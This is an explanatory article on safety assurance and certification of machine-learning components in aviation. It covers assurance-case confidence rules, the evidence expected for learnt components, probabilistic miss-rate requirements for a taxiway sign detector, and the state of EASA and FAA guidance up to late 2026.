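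In the approach described in the 2023 talk, engineers can attach a condition to a piece of evidence. The evidence might count only if a signal has arrived for the last three time steps. Another condition, used for an underwater vehicle's learnt controller, compares a score for unfamiliar inputs with a threshold of 20. AdvoCATE colours the evidence green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty or red for very low confidence, and works out the colours of the claims above it.

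A claim with several sub-claims is green only if all of them are green. Under the strict rule, one red sub-claim makes the claim red. Under the permissive rule, the claim is red only if at least one sub-claim is red and none is green. Suppose the camera is working and the controller is responding, but the image is unlike anything in the training data. The strict rule makes the taxiing claim red. Under the permissive rule as Denney and colleagues state it, the claim is not red, but it does not meet their definition of orange either. Engineers would have to settle that case before relying on the colours. For taxiing, the strict rule seems right, because a working camera does not help if the network misreads the image.

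Denney and colleagues raise the possible objection that an argument which needs correction after approval was invalid when the regulator accepted it. They say that engineers should not update arguments frequently, and that operational data should mainly confirm that the system stays within the approved risk. Similarly, Asaadi and colleagues say that a computed probability can change during a mission and trigger a response from the aircraft, but that people should revise the written argument between missions.

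The talk also includes a rule for revising risk estimates. If engineers expect an event m times in N missions, its estimated probability is p = m/N, and they should see it about kp times in the next k missions. A larger number, x, changes the estimate to

p′ = (m + x)/(N + k)

For instance, after 5 events in 1,000 missions, the engineers would expect one in the next 200. If four occur, the estimated rate rises from 0.005 to 9/1,200, or 0.0075, per mission. The engineers then recalculate the risk of the accident itself. If it exceeds the safety target, they stop operations. If it has risen but is still below the target, they can strengthen a barrier or accept the increase.

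This works better for common events than for rare ones. If the estimate is one event in a million missions and the true rate is ten times worse, there is still a 99% chance that a thousand missions will pass without an event. Counting causes and barrier failures, as Denney and colleagues propose, therefore makes sense because they happen more often than accidents. But to estimate accident risk from those counts, engineers again have to assume that the barriers fail independently, which may not be true. For example, a shadow across the runway could mislead the neural network and also go undetected by the monitor for unfamiliar images.

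## From model performance to aircraft hazards, and what regulators ask for, 2023–2026

Šljivo's colleagues did the group's work on how a model's errors become aircraft hazards. His profile in Akademski imenik lists avionics among his main fields, along with space and cars, but he has published very little on machine learning in aircraft apart from the 2023 paper with Denney and Menzies on verification tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names Pai as an author of another 2023 paper, *Assurance-driven design of machine learning-based functionality in an aviation systems context*, which the dblp bibliography does not list among Šljivo's publications.

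### Claims about the data and the model

In 2024, fourteen of those colleagues, including Agogino and Brat, wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a memorandum to help the FAA and the industry develop guidance. It describes the evidence that developers would need for a machine-learnt component. It covers only neural networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, so reviewers have a fixed model to examine. That is an advantage over the generative AI systems that Lee and colleagues discuss, where an outside supplier may change the model after approval.

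Developers have to support claims about the data as well as the model:

| Claim | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The data are representative | They contain the conditions of service in the right proportions | Comparison of the data with the distributions in the operational design domain |
| The data are complete | They cover every parameter of the domain and the valid combinations | Coverage measurements; extra cases generated from formal requirements |
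| The data are accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | Checks that every region labelled "runway" shows a runway |
| The data are relevant | They suit the model's task and surroundings | Comparison with the model's requirements |
| The model generalizes | It performs as required on new inputs from its domain | Errors on separate test data, compared with errors on the training data |
| The model is robust | It keeps its intended behaviour when inputs vary within set bounds | Formal proofs about small changes to an input |
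| The component does not contribute to failure conditions | Its unintended behaviour cannot harm the aircraft or the people in it | Hazard analysis, simulated searches for failures, monitors |

The operational design domain connects many of these claims. Engineers might describe the domain of a runway-sign detector with five parameters: the sun's height, the sun's direction, rain, distance from the sign and dirt on the lens. With four ranges for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a complete data set needs images for all those that can occur. But Agogino and colleagues point out that such completeness assumes the engineers have identified every relevant parameter. If nobody thought of snow piled against signs, the data could cover the whole domain without including any images of it. Safety contracts can also omit conditions that nobody thought of.

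Representative data can also produce a poor model. If one image in a thousand shows a sign, a model that never reports one is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Developers can discourage this by training the model on equal numbers of images with and without signs. Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that such a data set is biased but consider the bias desirable. They also want the test data to have the same distribution as the training data, but balanced test data can greatly understate the share of detections that are false in service. Suppose the model misses 10 per cent of signs and reports a sign in 1 per cent of the images without one. About 1 per cent of its detections are false on balanced test data, compared with about 92 per cent in service, where only one image in a thousand shows a sign. Developers would need a second, representative test set to discover this.

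Evidence about unintended behaviour is harder to obtain because developers cannot rely on tracing as they do for conventional software. Agogino and colleagues say that developers can still trace simple inputs such as airspeed or air temperature to the operational design domain, but that traceability for images is a known gap. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by extracting rules from a trained network, such as "if these neurons show this pattern, the answer is a sign", and checking them with verification tools. The size of large networks limits such formal methods. Another technique, adaptive stress testing, uses machine learning to search simulations for disturbances that make the component fail. It can find failures that random tests miss, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

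Monitors can protect the aircraft from some of the remaining errors by checking whether an image belongs to the operational design domain before the network receives it, whether the surroundings match the design assumptions, and whether the network's output is plausible. Agogino and colleagues expect the rest of the component to filter out images the model cannot handle, so the claim about the model depends on the filter.

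They leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. They note that the usual measures of model performance do not readily relate to safety objectives. Pai, one of the fourteen, took up the second problem in his 2025 paper.

### How many missed images an aircraft can tolerate

Pai's example is an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from a 2024 design by Dmitriev and co-authors. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network detects No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The pilot should see the sign anyway, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure condition, with a quantitative safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree gives the sign detector a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per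 taxi operation, or two missed signs in 10,000 operations.

At the maximum taxiing speed of about 15.4 metres per second, the system has about 1.2 seconds to recognise a sign. The greatest distance at which it must detect a sign is 85 metres. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction and another 20 metres while braking, which leaves about 19 metres for recognition. The component uses a sequence of 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order.

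The component therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses each image with probability 0.1, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This is a quarter of the permitted value. The same calculation shows how much depends on the number of detections required:

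| Detections needed out of 12 | Probability of missing the sign | Meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 6 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | No |

Five detections would make missed signs rarer but false warnings more likely. Pai left false warnings out of the calculation, and he says this makes the requirements too optimistic. He also assumed that the camera works normally and that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign.

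With six detections needed, the component just meets the target if the network misses 12.4 per cent of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin, and then works out how many test images engineers need to measure the rate. The number η must satisfy

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured rate and δ is the permitted chance of a larger error. He takes half of the margin, ε = 0.012, and δ = 0.001, which gives 26,393 independent images. If the network misses 10 per cent of them, engineers can be at least 99.9 per cent confident that its true miss rate is no more than 11.2 per cent. The formula works for any distribution of images, so it tends to overestimate the number. It is also sensitive to the margin, since halving ε quadruples the number of images.

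### Twelve images of the same sign

The independence assumption is doubtful because the 12 images show the same sign within about a second, and low sun would affect them all. If the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the probability of missing the sign is 0.1, the same as for a single image and 500 times the target.

Even rare clusters of misses can push the rate of missed signs above the permitted level. Suppose glare causes the network to miss all 12 images on one approach in 1,000, and on every other approach it has an independent 9.9 per cent chance of missing each image. Its overall miss rate is just under 10 per cent, so it meets the requirement for individual images. But it misses about one sign in 950, which is five times the permitted rate.

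Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He replies that the independence assumption serves to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the component with realistic, correlated images. They must verify it against all ten requirements, including the original limit on missed signs. A component that passes them all meets the safety objective, so the reply is sound to that extent.

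Pai also argues that random failure lies between the best and worst possible behaviour, so the requirements derived from it are the "tolerable worst-case". The glare example shows that this is wrong for the requirement on individual images. Developers can use the 10 per cent figure as a goal when they train the network, but they can infer little from meeting it about how often the aircraft will miss a sign, so it is not good evidence of safety.

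Engineers could answer that question directly by testing complete approaches. If the component missed no sign in about 15,000 independent approaches, they could be 95 per cent confident that it met the target. For 99.9 per cent confidence, they would need about 34,500 approaches without a miss. Either test is practical for a minor failure condition, especially if a realistic simulator can supply some of the approaches.

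Correlation also affects the 26,393 test images. Engineers could collect that many by taking 12 images on each of 2,200 approaches, but images from the same approach would not be independent. One image from each of 26,393 approaches would be much better, provided the approaches covered many airports and weather conditions.

### Guidance in late 2026

Aviation still has no certification process for AI-based systems, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Regulators and industry committees are developing several kinds of guidance.

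The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It sets objectives that developers must provide evidence of meeting. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes learning assurance as the central part of this approach and EASA's equivalent of development assurance for conventional software. Learning assurance depends on a description of how people will use the system and on the operational design domain. Pai says that the concept paper does not explain how to derive a model's required performance from a safety objective. His method could supply that step. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, by September 2026, EASA was moving towards requirements for particular domains of aviation.

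The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods and does not give applicants a procedure to follow. The FAA is also working with EASA. Ryan (2026) reported in June, in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, that the two agencies' leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

Industry committees in Europe and the United States are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In a 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described it as still in development. In a 2023 talk, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Pai and his co-presenters called the planned document, then numbered AS6983, a process standard. Elements of Pai's method have informed the committees' work.

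The FAA has also sponsored research on an approach that relies on explicit argument. In a 2026 report, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE applied the Overarching Properties to a system that uses machine learning to help align an aircraft with the runway. Under the three properties, developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety. Agogino and colleagues have a similar idea of fitness for purpose, in which a component's contribution must match a validated intention and must not cause harm.

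The last two columns below are an interpretation of how these approaches work. The regulators have not classified them this way.

| Approach | Position in late 2026 | Role of an assurance case | Place for contracts or live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Published guidance, with domain-specific requirements to follow | Permitted, but developers mainly have to meet objectives | Contracts could record the operational design domain; live data could test it |
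| FAA roadmap | Plan for future methods | Neither required nor excluded | Depends on the methods the FAA adopts |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | In development | Probably optional, since the standard concerns the development process | Contracts could connect the learnt component to the rest of the system |
| Overarching Properties | FAA-sponsored research | Required in substance, because developers must argue for each property | Both could supply parts of the argument |

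Process objectives give developers a clear list of tasks and let regulators treat applicants alike. But standards based on such objectives normally record what experts agree is good practice. Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, point out that such practices are hard to establish for machine learning, particularly if developers cannot test in flight before certification. That is a good reason to ask for an explicit argument, at least until there is more experience.

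The sign detector's developers, for example, could collect representative data, test the network on 26,393 images and record a miss rate below 10 per cent. They might then satisfy a list of objectives about data and model performance even if the network's misses came in clusters. In an assurance case, they would have to justify how they got from the rate of missed images to the rate of missed signs, and a reviewer could challenge the assumption that the misses were independent. The argument would help only if the reviewer understood enough probability to do so.

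### Contracts and live data for a sign detector

Researchers in the car industry have already written contracts for learnt components. Pai cites work on pedestrian detection that treats a performance requirement as a guarantee that holds if the inputs meet certain assumptions. A contract for his sign detector could assume that the camera works, the images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and the scene is within the operational design domain. It would then guarantee that the component misses no more than two signs in 10,000.

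Šljivo's distinction between strong and weak assumptions would be useful here. The order of the images matters at every airport, so it belongs in a strong assumption. A lower miss rate at airports without low sun could be stated in a weak contract, which an airline would use only where it applied. But a list of permitted conditions alone cannot support a guarantee about probability, because the miss rate varies with the amount of glare. The contract would also have to state how common difficult scenes may be, and someone would have to measure that frequency at each airport.

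Those proportions can also change after approval. Pai notes that the miss rate stays constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable. Agogino and colleagues suggest gathering data in service to confirm that the model still performs as well as it did in testing. A dynamic assurance case could connect such data to the claim about missed signs. Airport maps would make this easier than it was for the Troupe rovers, because engineers could check the detector's results against the known positions of signs.

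An airline that counted only missed signs would get slow feedback. At the permitted rate, it would expect only two in 10,000 approaches, so it would learn very little from seeing one or three. It could also count approaches on which the network missed at least five of the 12 images. If misses were independent and occurred at the permitted rate of 10 per cent, there should be about 43 such approaches in 10,000. If the airline found 200 while the overall miss rate was still 10 per cent, it would know that the misses were clustered, and it could investigate before many signs had gone undetected.

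Someone would also have to justify trusting the counts, since an old map might omit a newly installed sign. Asaadi and colleagues face the same problem with their run-time calculations for the taxiing aircraft. They present these calculations as a complement to assurance during design and leave a full assurance argument for them to future work.
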